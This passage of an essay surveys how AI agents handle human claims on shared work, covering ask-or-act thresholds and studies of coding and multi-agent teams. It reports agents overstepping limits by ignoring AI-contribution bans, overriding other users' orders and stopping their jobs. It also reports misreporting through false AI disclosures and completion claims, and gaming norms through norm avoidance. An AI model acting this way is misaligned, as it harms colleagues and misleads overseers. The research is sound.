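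Frequent edits do not prove that the files match what people do, since many edits may only update a build command. An older study that Hora and colleagues cite found that most projects deviate from their own written contribution process. Also, 74.0 percent of the directives in Zarzycki's census have no stated reason. If a team writes "do not take issues claimed within two weeks" without explaining that the rule is meant to avoid wasted work, an agent cannot tell that day fifteen is a poor time to start if the person who claimed the issue has just posted half a fix.

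Leaving norms unwritten also makes things harder for newcomers. Avery and colleagues built their tool partly for people who had not been present when a community settled its expectations, and an agent is always in that position. Without a written norm, it will guess or treat every open issue as free to take, rather than use tact as a colleague would.

As a compromise, a team could use RepoNorm's format to store the two-week norm as "observed", with links to the discussions behind it, so that neither people nor agents mistake it for a decision. RepoNorm's files took about nine minutes per project version to produce, so a project could regenerate them often to keep them current. RepoNorm also has a page where maintainers can accept or reject doubtful norms, although He and colleagues tested only an automated reviewer. Human review matters more for ownership norms, because they exist partly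 through the team's agreement. If Marek thinks that claims last two weeks and Joan thinks they last until the claimant gives up, a miner cannot settle the question from the records and should report the disagreement to both of them instead of choosing a number.

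## Choosing between acting, asking and holding back

An agent can use comments, rebukes and old disputes to estimate how likely it is that a task belongs to someone, but it still has to decide whether to do the work, ask first or leave it alone. It will sometimes redo Marek's work if it always acts, and will keep interrupting him if it always asks.

### The calculation

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, based a similar choice on expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

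For ownership, let *p* be the probability that someone else owns the task. Suppose that doing a free task is worth 10 and doing an owned one is worth −40, to cover the wasted work and lost trust. Asking costs 2, and the agent then does the work only if the task turns out to be free. Leaving the task is worth 0. These invented numbers give the following expected utilities:

$$\text{act: } 10(1-p) - 40p = 10 - 50p$$

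$$\text{ask: } 10(1-p) - 2 = 8 - 10p$$

$$\text{leave: } 0$$

Acting beats asking when 10 − 50*p* is greater than 8 − 10*p*, which means *p* is below 0.05. Asking beats leaving the task alone when 8 − 10*p* is greater than 0, which means *p* is below 0.8. The agent should therefore act when *p* is below 0.05, ask when it is between 0.05 and 0.8, and leave the task alone when it is above 0.8. If the agent can't ask, it should act when *p* is below 0.2 and otherwise leave the task alone.

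In most of the earlier inference examples, the agent should ask. A 0.30 chance that a task has an owner is high enough to ask. One rebuke raised that chance to 0.79, still just low enough to ask, and a second raised it to 0.97, where the agent should leave the task alone.

Asking also shortens the wait on a silent claim. In the earlier model, a claim still had a 7 percent chance of being live after 30 days, so the agent should ask even then. An agent that only waited could not act until about day 34, while one that asked on day 14 and got no reply could act on about day 19. This assumes that the team regards a claim as over once the claimant has given up.

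### How the thresholds move

Let *b* be the benefit of doing a free task, *h* the harm of doing an owned one, and *c* the downside of asking. The agent should act when *p* is below *c*/*h*, leave the task when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*b*, and ask in between. If *c* is more than *bh*/(*b* + *h*), which is 8 in the example, asking is never the best choice.

| Situation | Benefit | Harm | Cost of asking | Act below | Leave above |
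|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| The owner is busy with something else | 10 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| The question interrupts a whole channel | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The owner can easily undo the act | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Nobody can undo the act | 10 | 400 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.80 |
| The work is worth ten times as much | 100 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

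When a question would place a greater burden on the person receiving it, the agent should act on some tasks it would otherwise have asked about and leave others alone. The burden depends on who the person is and how many questions they have already had that day. If several people's agents share a workspace, the team may also want rules to stop each agent from asking the same person the same question.

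An agent can easily overestimate how much of its action the owner of the work can undo. Marek can revert the agent's fix in a minute, but he can't get back the morning he spent on his own version. A chat message is harder to undo because colleagues have usually read it by the time anyone deletes it.

In the last row of the table, a more valuable task gives the agent more reason to ask but no more reason to act without asking, because asking still secures the benefit if the task is free to take. The agent that found a better payment limit in the logs had a good reason to write to Joan, but the money at stake did not entitle it to change the limit without asking her. Urgency does give an agent more reason to act without asking, because more is lost the longer it waits for an answer.

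Questions also go unanswered. If half of them do, and the agent then does what it would have done without asking, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.6, assuming silence is no evidence about ownership. Silence was less of a problem for LookOut. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and the user could still open the calendar by hand.

The agent should look for the answer itself before asking anyone. When *p* is 0.3, asking has an expected utility of 5. If the comments under the issue settle the question, the agent gets the same information without bothering anyone, and the expected utility rises to 7. Horvitz also recommended that a program that is unsure should do it correctly but by "doing less". When LookOut could not tell which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. An agent that is unsure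 about Marek's bug could add a way to reproduce the fault, which anyone may do, and leave the fix to him.

LookOut served one person, who benefited from its good guesses and was harmed by its bad ones. When Ines's agent takes Marek's bug, she gets the fix and he bears the harm. An agent that counted only her interests would put the harm close to zero and always act. The −40 therefore reflects a decision about how much Marek's interests count, and the team should make that decision. LookOut let users set the two thresholds directly, and a team could do something similar in an instruction file with a line such as "ask before working on anything claimed in the last month". That would probably work better than exact numbers, since no agent can reliably tell a 4 percent chance from a 6 percent one.

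### What coding agents did with written rules

A written ban leaves little to calculate. If a project accepts no AI-generated code, an agent that has read the ban knows that it should not contribute. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents obey such rules. They collected 455 of them from 102 open-source communities and built RepoComplianceBench, a benchmark of 106 issues from 49 repositories (the stores that hold projects' code). Each issue tests one type of rule:

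- **Refuse.** The project bans AI contributions, so the agent must decline and give that as its reason.
- **Disclose.** The agent must truthfully state that AI did the work.
- **Verify.** The agent must run the checks that the project requires.
- **Handoff.** The agent must leave a particular step, such as opening the pull request, to a human.

Refusal and handoff are restraint rules, like most ownership norms, while disclosure and verification add a step.

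In each run, an agent received an issue and a copy of the project from before anyone had fixed the issue. The researchers removed the later history so that the agent could not look up the answer. They also checked that the rule was already in force at that point. The agent delivered its code changes and a pull request description.

The researchers first ran every agent unaided, then tried three forms of steering. For the reminder, they added one sentence to AGENTS.md telling the agent to comply with the project's AI policy. For the quotation, they put the rule itself in that file. For feedback, when an unaided run had broken the rule, they sent the agent a single message naming the clause and asking it to fix its submission.

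A language model judged most of the results against human-written criteria and had to cite evidence from the run. People later checked a random sample of its decisions and found no errors. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied. The feedback rows include runs that complied from the start and those that complied after the message.

| Rule | Steering | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
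|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Reminder | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Refuse | Quotation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse | Feedback | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Disclose | None | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| Disclose | Reminder | 14 | 31 | 60 | 37 |
| Disclose | Quotation | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
| Disclose | Feedback | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Verify | None | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| Verify | Reminder | 48 | 8 | 84 | 46 |
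| Verify | Quotation | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| Verify | Feedback | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Handoff | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handoff | Feedback | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unaided agents rarely looked for the rules. Excluding cases where the coding tool had already loaded the rule, they opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5 percent). Projects can make rules needlessly hard to find by splitting them across files. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, put their rules on refusal and handoff in AGENTS.md but those on disclosure and verification in the contributing guide and the pull-request template.

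When a rule added a step and agents skipped it, they complied once somebody pointed out the omission. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4 percent of unaided runs and in every run after feedback. According to the paper's abstract, reminders and quotations also improved verification, but the paper's figures show no such effect. Quotations improved disclosure for every agent except DeepSeek.

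Some of the disclosures were false. DeepSeek and GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes signed their work as "Claude", and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. Yang and colleagues point out that the software running the model already has a record of which model it is and could fill in the name automatically.

Agents did much worse on the restraint rules. In 118 unaided runs on projects that ban AI contributions, no agent declined because of the ban. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution, but only because it had failed to solve the issue or abandoned it. When the agent had loaded a file quoting the ban, only GPT-5.5 refused, in 3 of 30 runs. When told of the ban and asked to withdraw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. No agent handed over the reserved step in 37 unaided runs, and after feedback only DeepSeek did, in 3 of 9. RepoNorm's gains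 also came mainly from rules that add a step, such as writing a changelog entry.

These samples are small. Zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6 percent, and zero handoffs in 9 runs with a rate of up to 33.6 percent. Seven withdrawals in 30 could reflect a true rate from about 10 to 42 percent. There were too few cases to estimate how a reminder or a quotation affects handoff. The issues were all simple, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that may behave differently.

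The rules also concern what AI may contribute, and none protects another person's claim to an issue. Nobody in the benchmark had written "I'll take this". An agent might find it easier to respect a claim than to obey a ban, because it can still be useful by working on another issue in the same project. It might also find it harder, because it has to notice the claim in a comment thread and few projects write down what a claim forbids.

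### Why the agents did not stop

Yang and colleagues suspect that coding agents treat "I should not contribute here" as a failure because training never rewards them for stopping. Consistent with this, the agents ran a check when told to, but mostly kept finished work when told to withdraw it. The researchers conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it.

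That can only be part of the explanation. The agents saw the ban in the quotation before they had written anything, so they had no work to undo, and three of the four still never refused. Yang and colleagues also argue that stronger models are more stubborn, because GPT-5.5 withdrew none of its contributions and the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew two of 30. A difference of two runs is too small to support that claim.

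The agents may instead have put the user's request to fix an issue above the project's ban, which came from people who were not their users. The AGENTS.md convention and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec both support that priority, so an agent that ignored a quoted ban was arguably working as designed. This explanation fits the feedback results less well, because the message in the session asked the agent to withdraw and nobody was still insisting on a contribution.

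The test may also have pushed the agents towards contributing, because it gave them an issue to fix and a pull-request description to fill in, and offered no other way to succeed. The researchers counted the code changes and the description as a submission, although nothing reached the real project. A developer may fix a bug in a private copy of a project that bans AI code, and an agent could reasonably leave its user to decide whether to send the fix. This objection weakens the figures for unaided refusal. It does less to excuse the handoff failures, because an agent could comply by stopping to ask, and the researchers would have ended the run and counted it as a success.

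Training seems the most plausible main cause, because the other two explanations don't account well for an agent that keeps its contribution after being asked directly to withdraw it. Nobody has yet tested this by rewarding an agent for declining when a rule requires it and measuring whether refusals rise.

A different test could help separate the explanations and also cover ownership. It would give the agent five open issues, one of which Marek had claimed, and ask it to fix any of them. An agent that chose an unclaimed issue, but took Marek's when it was the only one available, would know how to respect a claim but fail to do so under pressure to finish. An agent that took his issue in both cases would have a more basic problem.

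Until agents can hold back reliably, Yang and colleagues advise projects to enforce bans and human approvals from outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the merge or a bot that closes pull requests. These measures act late for ownership norms. An agent can add a missing disclosure after the work is done, but by the time a bot closes its fix for Marek's bug, Marek may have seen it and stopped working on his own. It would be better for the software that hands out tasks to check the assignee and recent comments first, and to withhold the issue or send Marek a question if *p* is too high. The agent would then not need to restrain itself, at least for claims the software can find.

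### Training an agent to hold back

Models that learned to hold back in group chats by using a silence token interrupted far less, but some then missed half of their chances to help. An agent trained on tasks that someone else has already claimed might similarly learn to leave every task alone, so its training would probably need to include many unclaimed tasks as well.

Developers can also write the desired behaviour down. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 guidelines drawn from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 papers. The two that apply to this choice are that an agent should fit its proactive behaviour to the way the team works, and that it should share the initiative with people on interdependent tasks. Developers can train a model to follow the guidelines or put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions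 that a model receives before a conversation. Yurrita and colleagues assume that the model can follow them, but RepoComplianceBench gives reason to doubt that a prompt is enough for restraint rules.

A more direct approach is to make compliance part of what the agent learns from. The 2026 thesis by Alcaraz does this with reinforcement learning. The pipeline takes its name, π-NoCCHIO, from the puppet Pinocchio, who chases rewards until a cricket advises him on right and wrong. It works roughly as follows:

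1. The agent acts in a simulated world and earns a reward for progress on its task.
2. Advisors that represent different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, put forward arguments about whether a norm applies in this situation. One argument can suspend a norm, and another can reinstate it.
3. A judging component weighs the arguments and determines whether the agent has broken a norm that applies.
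4. The agent learns from this verdict as well as from the reward.

Ownership norms have exceptions with the same structure. The rule "Do not fix a claimed bug" would apply by default. An argument that the claim has lapsed would suspend the rule, and a progress report from Marek this morning would reinstate the rule.

The pipeline builds partly on an earlier design in which the agent gives compliance priority over its reward, so no reward can lead it to knowingly commit a violation. By contrast, a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. Suppose an agent under a fixed penalty cannot ask, loses 40 for acting on an owned task, and earns 1,000 for finishing a free one. Its best policy is to act unless it is more than 96 percent sure that somebody owns the task.

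Alcaraz also identifies a problem with such training called norm avoidance, in which the agent games a norm instead of obeying it, for example by making the norm no longer apply. An agent that had learned to leave bugs alone until their claims lapse might remove Marek's assignment itself, or message him at three in the morning and count his silence as consent. The thesis proposes ways to prevent this, but its experiments with the learning agent use simulated taxi worlds, and someone has to supply the norms in an explicit, structured form. These conditions are quite different from those of a language model that reads "I'll take this" under an issue.

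Microsoft proposed a similar order of priorities for its own language models in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that models must also stay within the bounds their operators request and may not expand their goals on their own. Any agents they delegate work to must observe at least the same limits.

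If Joan's company ran such a model and told it to leave claimed issues alone, the model would have to give up on Marek's bug even if that left Ines's request unfinished. It is less clear how the model should treat a claim in somebody else's project, where neither Microsoft nor the operator made the rule. Under the draft, models should resist outside content that tries to change the code's core rules. A comment saying "I'll take this" doesn't change those rules and only narrows what the agent may do, so a model could respect it without conflict. But the principle of staying within the operator's bounds does not by itself require the model to do so.

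The draft has not yet shaped any model, so there is no evidence of whether Microsoft's models will follow it. Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. If developers train later models on user ratings, those models' behavior will also depend heavily on how users like Ines rate an agent that reports leaving Marek's bug alone.

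## Several people's agents in one workspace

So far, only Ines has used an agent in the team's work. Suppose Marek, Joan and Noor now each have one. On Thursday night, Ines's agent is about to fix a bug that Marek has claimed, and it asks Marek's agent first, as a considerate colleague would. Marek's agent is busy with the refund page and isn't going to work on the bug that night, so it agrees. Ten minutes later the fix is in the program, though Marek was asleep the whole time and never gave up the bug.

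Ines's agent did ask, but it asked another agent, which gave away work that Marek would have kept. The two agents settled the matter without him, before he could object. Apache's lazy consensus gives people 72 hours to object, and few agents would wait that long unless told to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out more generally that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

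In some software, an agent already cannot give consent on a person's behalf. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can run a team of agents for one user. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, it labels messages between these agents as coming from another agent. A teammate cannot approve a permission prompt for the user, and an agent that was denied an action is not allowed to pass it to a teammate. These rules protect the person who runs the agents but not Marek's claim, because an agent can fix a claimed bug without triggering a permission prompt.

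### A shared order that any agent can edit

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what happens when each user has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings. In 25 of the scenarios, personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people put together a group food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. One person in each of these has a particular request, such as getting just a side dish or paying extra to make the trip cheaper for everyone else. Nine of the requests concern safety, such as eating early because of medication. A run succeeds if the final order or booking meets the request.

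The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Coordinator:** one agent serves everybody.
- **Peer-to-peer team:** each person has an agent, and the agents can message one another.
- **Silent team:** each person has an agent, and the agents cannot exchange messages.

The coordinator kept the request in 88 percent of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 75 percent with Claude Sonnet 5. Peer-to-peer teams kept it in 44 and 37 percent, respectively, and silent teams rarely did.

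Agents often undid what another person had asked for. Paliskara and colleagues call an edit an override if it violates the request and leaves that person worse off, for instance by removing the dish they wanted. At least one override occurred in 72.5 percent of peer-to-peer runs with Opus 5, 74.0 percent with Sonnet 5, 64.5 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 76.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra. In one run, Sonnet 5 agents made 519 overrides. These figures cover only the one request tracked in each scenario, so they leave out harm to other people's orders.

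### House rules in every agent's AGENTS.md

An obvious explanation is that nobody had told the agents which items they could change. Paliskara and colleagues tested this by putting house rules in each agent's AGENTS.md file and checking that the rules reached the agent's system prompt. For food orders, the rules banned removing or swapping another person's items unless that person's assistant had agreed by direct message. Nobody was allowed to check out until everyone had something in the cart, and whoever opened the cart "owns the checkout button".

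They reran the peer-to-peer teams on all 25 scenarios, with about 2,400 usable runs for each model:

| | Opus 5, no rules | Opus 5, rules | Sonnet 5, no rules | Sonnet 5, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that kept the request | 44% | 58% | 37% | 61% |
| Runs with an override | 72.5% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Override runs that restored the request by checkout | 44.9% | 49.2% | 36.4% | 57.4% |
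| Overrides of another person's items, per run | 2.5 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Share of those made before any message from that person's agent | 97.0% | 92.9% | 96.6% | 91.4% |
| Runs with an override of another person's items | 64.5% | 61.7% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
| Completed orders that left somebody out | 13.1% | 7.3% | 27.7% | 16.7% |
| Runs with an invented claim about a person | 57.6% | 57.3% | 53.3% | 55.7% |

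The rules helped, but both models still performed well below the coordinator. Sonnet 5 made far fewer overrides, but Opus 5 overrode the request in as many runs as before. About a third of Opus 5's gain could come from completing more orders (96 percent instead of 87), since an unfinished order counts as a failure.

More than nine in ten overrides of another person's items still came before that person's agent had sent any message, so the agent could not have agreed. The true rate of edits without consent may be higher, because this count leaves out edits made after the agent had sent a message about something else. But the etiquette printed for one trip asks for sign-offs without banning changes to another traveller's entry, so some of these edits may have broken no written rule.

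A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages did more. Agents had usually sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context at checkout in only 47 to 67 percent of completed runs, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated failed runs with the check, Opus 5 kept the request in 73.1 percent of them, compared with 45.5 percent when the runs were repeated without it. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62.3 and 30.3 percent. Part of the problem therefore lay in how the test delivered messages, though people make the same mistake when they place an order before opening the group chat.

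### Scope and ownership

In the shared cart, agents harmed people by overriding them. They can also do harm by helping each other. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, describe a shared workspace with these parts:

$$\langle N, D, X, G, \text{own}, R_1, \dots, R_n, R_D \rangle$$

- *N* is the set of active agents, numbered 1 to *n*. Agent *i* has its own reward *Rᵢ*, and the agents share no common reward.
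- *D* stands for absent teams, treated as one party. They depend on the workspace but take no actions and read no messages. *R* with the label *D* measures how well the workspace serves them.
- *X* is the set of shared resources, such as files and settings.
- *G* is a reviewer who can change any resource on request, but is not always available. When available, *G* approves only changes that do not harm *D*.
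- "own" assigns each resource to an agent, the reviewer or the absent teams. An agent can change only what it owns, and must ask *G* for anything else.

Each agent also has a scope, *Tᵢ*, the set of resources its current task requires it to change. Scope can differ from ownership. Marek's agent may own a settings file that its task does not involve, while Ines's agent may need a change to that file without owning it. "Ownership" here means the technical ability to change the file, so it is closer to permission than to standing. Marek's agent could carry out Ines's request, but the intended workflow sends it to the reviewer.

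A favour is an unreviewed change that an agent makes outside its own scope and that another agent's task needs. If agent *j* changes the resources *W* to help agent *i*, the condition is

$$W \cap (T_i \setminus T_j) \neq \varnothing$$

This means that at least one changed resource lies in *i*'s scope but outside *j*'s. A change from state *s* to *s′* harms a party *k* if it lowers *k*'s reward, so that *Rₖ(s′)* < *Rₖ(s)*. A favour is harmful if it harms anyone other than the agent it was meant to help.

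Suppose the settings file tells the billing program to round amounts to four decimal places. Ines's agent needs invoices rounded to two. Marek's agent owns the file but is working on the refund page. The accountants, who are away, have a tax report that reads the same setting and needs all four places. A reward of 1 means that a party's work succeeds:

| What Marek's agent does | Ines | Marek | Accountants |
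|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes the setting from four to two | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds a separate setting for invoices | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either change is a favour, because the file is in the scope of Ines's agent and outside the scope of Marek's. Changing the existing setting is a harmful favour, even though both active agents succeed and neither notices a problem. Choudhury and colleagues call this opportunity "avoidable" because a safe favour also exists. If the program could hold only one rounding setting, every possible favour would be harmful and the opportunity would be "conflicting". If the accountants' report did not use the file, the opportunity would be "benign".

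The researchers tested pairs of agents from four model families, without telling them to help each other. When review was unavailable, agents often made changes for each other that their ownership allowed but the workflow did not. At least one such favour occurred in 58.8 percent of runs on small synthetic projects and in 95 percent on real ones. In tasks designed so that the obvious change would break something for the absent team, 43.7 percent of favours did harm, although a safe alternative always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 harmed the absent team in at most 1.4 percent of these favours, while the other three models' rates ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

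A rule limiting what helpers could edit prevented far more favours than a rule about where to send requests. In 20 runs per condition with GPT-6 Luna, agents did favours on 86 percent of tasks by default. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced this to 61 percent. Telling them to edit only what their own task required reduced it to zero, but the agents that needed help then completed none of their tasks while the reviewer was away.

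This restraint rule worked, while the house rules for shared orders mostly failed, plausibly because the helper could follow it and still complete its own task, which it did every time. In a shared cart, by contrast, an agent could often make room for its user's dish by removing someone else's. The models and tests also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Two coding agents on one codebase

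Dividing the work in advance would avoid many of these encounters, if agents kept to the division. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each had to add a different feature to the same code. The features were compatible, but in 77.3 percent of tasks their reference solutions conflicted. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

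Pairs of agents running the 2025 models GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In the version presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues add that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three in ten. Splitting the work therefore does not by itself make the tasks unmanageable.

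The agents were fairly good at dividing the code between them. When one of them sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4 percent of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. The agents also mentioned exact line numbers more often in runs without conflicts. But letting them exchange messages did not significantly raise their success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents settled where each would edit but not what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on their line ranges but never discussed the values that both features depended on.

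The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had heard what its partner was doing and went on as if that work did not exist. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise. One announced that it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the work as done, but the check was missing after the merge. Marek's "I'll take this" is useful because his colleagues expect him to follow through, and these agents gave their partners less reason to expect that. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents attach something that can be checked to a promise, such as the exact definition of the function they will add.

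### Rosters and roles

Several developers try to prevent these problems by writing down who owns what. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends a roster stating what each person and agent owns, a division of tasks that everyone has agreed to, and human involvement in decisions with hard trade-offs. It describes an Anthropic team that used agents to work through a backlog. One group of agents checked whether anyone was already working on each item, then scored the complexity of only those without an owner. Other agents then took on the simpler items. The agent in Ines's team failed to check for existing work in this way. Anthropic sells such agents, and its advice rests on internal experience without a comparison group.

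*Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for teams of Claude Code agents. Each agent owns one directory, called a workstation. Other agents must communicate with it by message and may not edit its files. Wang expanded this rule after a "helpful" lead agent reorganised a teammate's files. Ownership can also be divided within a file. The lead adds and removes rows in the team's register, but each teammate records in its own row when it last saved its notes.

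Messages have owners too. Wang first let recipients archive finished requests, but this caused two problems. When a request had several recipients, each left the archiving to another, and sometimes a recipient archived a request before the sender had seen the result. Wang now lets only the sender archive a request. Wang reports no measurements, so we can learn from these rules what went wrong in one project, but not how well the remedies work elsewhere.

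*Worse Together* has better evidence on what a named role can do. In another of its settings, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. Peer-to-peer teams running Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a coordinator achieved 64 percent. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four members to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, which Opus 5 agents never did.

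Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Stopping a minor job to make room for an important one can be right for the group, but no single user's agent was entitled to decide that. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to direct the others, teams of every size did better. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. A lead did not help with the shared orders, because the agent placing the order had often not read the request. Reserving checkout for one agent worked no better there than running the scenario again.

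### One lock from claim to release

A lock is a claim that software enforces. While one agent holds it, no other agent can take the same task. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a simple version, used by 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code:

1. An agent picks a task and writes a small text file into a folder called "current_tasks", for example `parse_if_statement.txt`.
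2. If another agent has claimed the same task, Git forces whichever came second to choose a different one.
3. The agent does the work in its own copy, merges in what the others have changed meanwhile, and uploads the result.
4. It deletes the text file, and a fresh session starts on another task.

The last step is easy to miss. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, held locks on a shared list too long, forgot to release them or failed while holding them. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because most were waiting. Some changed the list without taking the lock at all. Anthropic reports that teammates using Claude Code's task list sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

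Wang uses a test to decide when to release a lock, rather than a fixed time limit, which might take the task from an agent that is merely slow. A teammate counts as alive only if it answers a new message in the current session, and old status entries don't count. This is much harsher than the way people treat silence, but it suits an agent whose session has ended and who won't return to the task by itself. If Marek's agent crashes while working on his bug, only the agent's lock should end. Marek may still intend to fix the bug, so the system needs to record his claim separately from the lock.

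Cursor also tried a method without locks, so no agent could leave one behind. Any agent could read the shared list, and an update failed if the list had changed since the agent last read it. The same method would be a poor replacement for claims on the work itself, because Marek would learn that someone else had already fixed the bug only when he tried to submit his own fix.

Locks also fail when agents lock the same problem under different names. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel on hundreds of separate tests, but compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single large task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random each time, so that each agent ran into different bugs. In the billing program, one agent might lock "correct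 invoice totals" and another "make refunds match invoices", and both would end up fixing the tax bug. Assigning each file to one agent, as Anthropic advises, would prevent them from overwriting each other, but neither would learn that Marek was already working on the bug.

Some decisions affect more than the file they are recorded in. Joan's limit of three payment attempts is a number in a settings file, but the checkout page, the reminder emails and the agreement with the bank all depend on it. An agent that owns the checkout page could hold every lock it needs and still overrule Joan by adding its own retries there, without opening the settings file. A list of decisions next to the list of tasks, with an entry such as "payment attempts: ask Joan", would let the agent look up whom to ask. The agent would still have to recognise that adding two retries is a decision about payment attempts,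 not just a detail of the checkout page.

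## Detecting violations of ownership norms

Marek had claimed the bug in a comment, but no lock prevented Ines's agent from fixing it. A small team can rely on Marek to notice the duplicate work when he submits his own fix. Maintainers of a project that receives hundreds of pull requests a week may want software to detect it before he does, and that software needs an exact description of what to look for.

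### A live claim, a closed act and no consent

An act on a piece of work is a detectable violation if three conditions hold when it happens:

1. Someone else holds a live claim to the work.
2. The act is closed, meaning that the group's norms forbid it to others without the claimant's consent.
3. The record contains no consent from the claimant, or from anyone entitled to overrule the claimant.

A detector will raise a false alarm if Marek told Ines over lunch that her agent could take the bug, because the record contains no consent. It will also miss a real violation if he claimed the bug over lunch. MJ Rathbun's pull request to Matplotlib falls outside the definition, because nobody had claimed that issue.

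| Part | What a project's log usually records | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Assignments, draft pull requests and comments, with dates | Claims made in meetings; whether the project counts a comment as a claim |
| Whether it is live | The claimant's last visible activity | Why the claimant has gone quiet |
| The act | The account, the changed files and any linked issue | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
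| Whether it is closed | The contributing guide, if it covers the act | Unwritten exceptions, such as spelling fixes |
| Consent | Replies in the thread | Email, private chat and conversation |

The assignee field, the simplest evidence that someone has claimed a piece of work, is often empty. *Analyzing GitHub Issues and Pull Requests in nf-core Pipelines* (2026) reports that only 17.13 percent of issues and pull requests had an assignee in nf-core, a community that builds software for analysing biological data. The share for issues alone may differ, but a detector that read only this field would probably miss most owners in nf-core.

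Silence is hard to interpret too. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) lists several reasons why work stalls, including failing tests, a dependency on someone else's release, an unsettled design and confusion about who should act next. A claimant who is waiting for a reviewer looks the same in a log of dates as one who has given up. A detector that treats every claim as expired after 14 quiet days would be right about the claimant who gave up but would miss violations against the one who is still waiting.

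### Rules over event logs

The cheapest detector compares fields in the log. *Check PR Issue Action*, an add-on for GitHub projects, can work like this:

1. It runs when someone opens a pull request or adds changes to one.
2. It looks for a linked issue, or for a phrase such as "Closes #123" in the description.
3. It compares the issue's assignee with the pull request's author.
4. If they differ, it posts a warning or closes the pull request, depending on the project's settings.

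The result is easy to explain and check. But this detector would have missed the violation in Marek's team. Marek had claimed the bug in a comment, so the issue had no assignee, and the agent had found the bug in the code, so it may have had no issue to link. The add-on also skips pull requests from bot accounts, so it would check an agent using Ines's account but not one with its own bot account.

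More elaborate rules can combine many kinds of data. Win, Wang and Tan (2023), in *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects*, read 316 GitHub issues and pull requests in which people had raised ethical complaints and sorted the complaints into 15 types. They then built Etor, a tool that checks for six of these types, and ran it on 195,621 issues and pull requests from 1,765 popular projects. Four of the six touch on ownership:

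| Type | What Etor looks for | Flags | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
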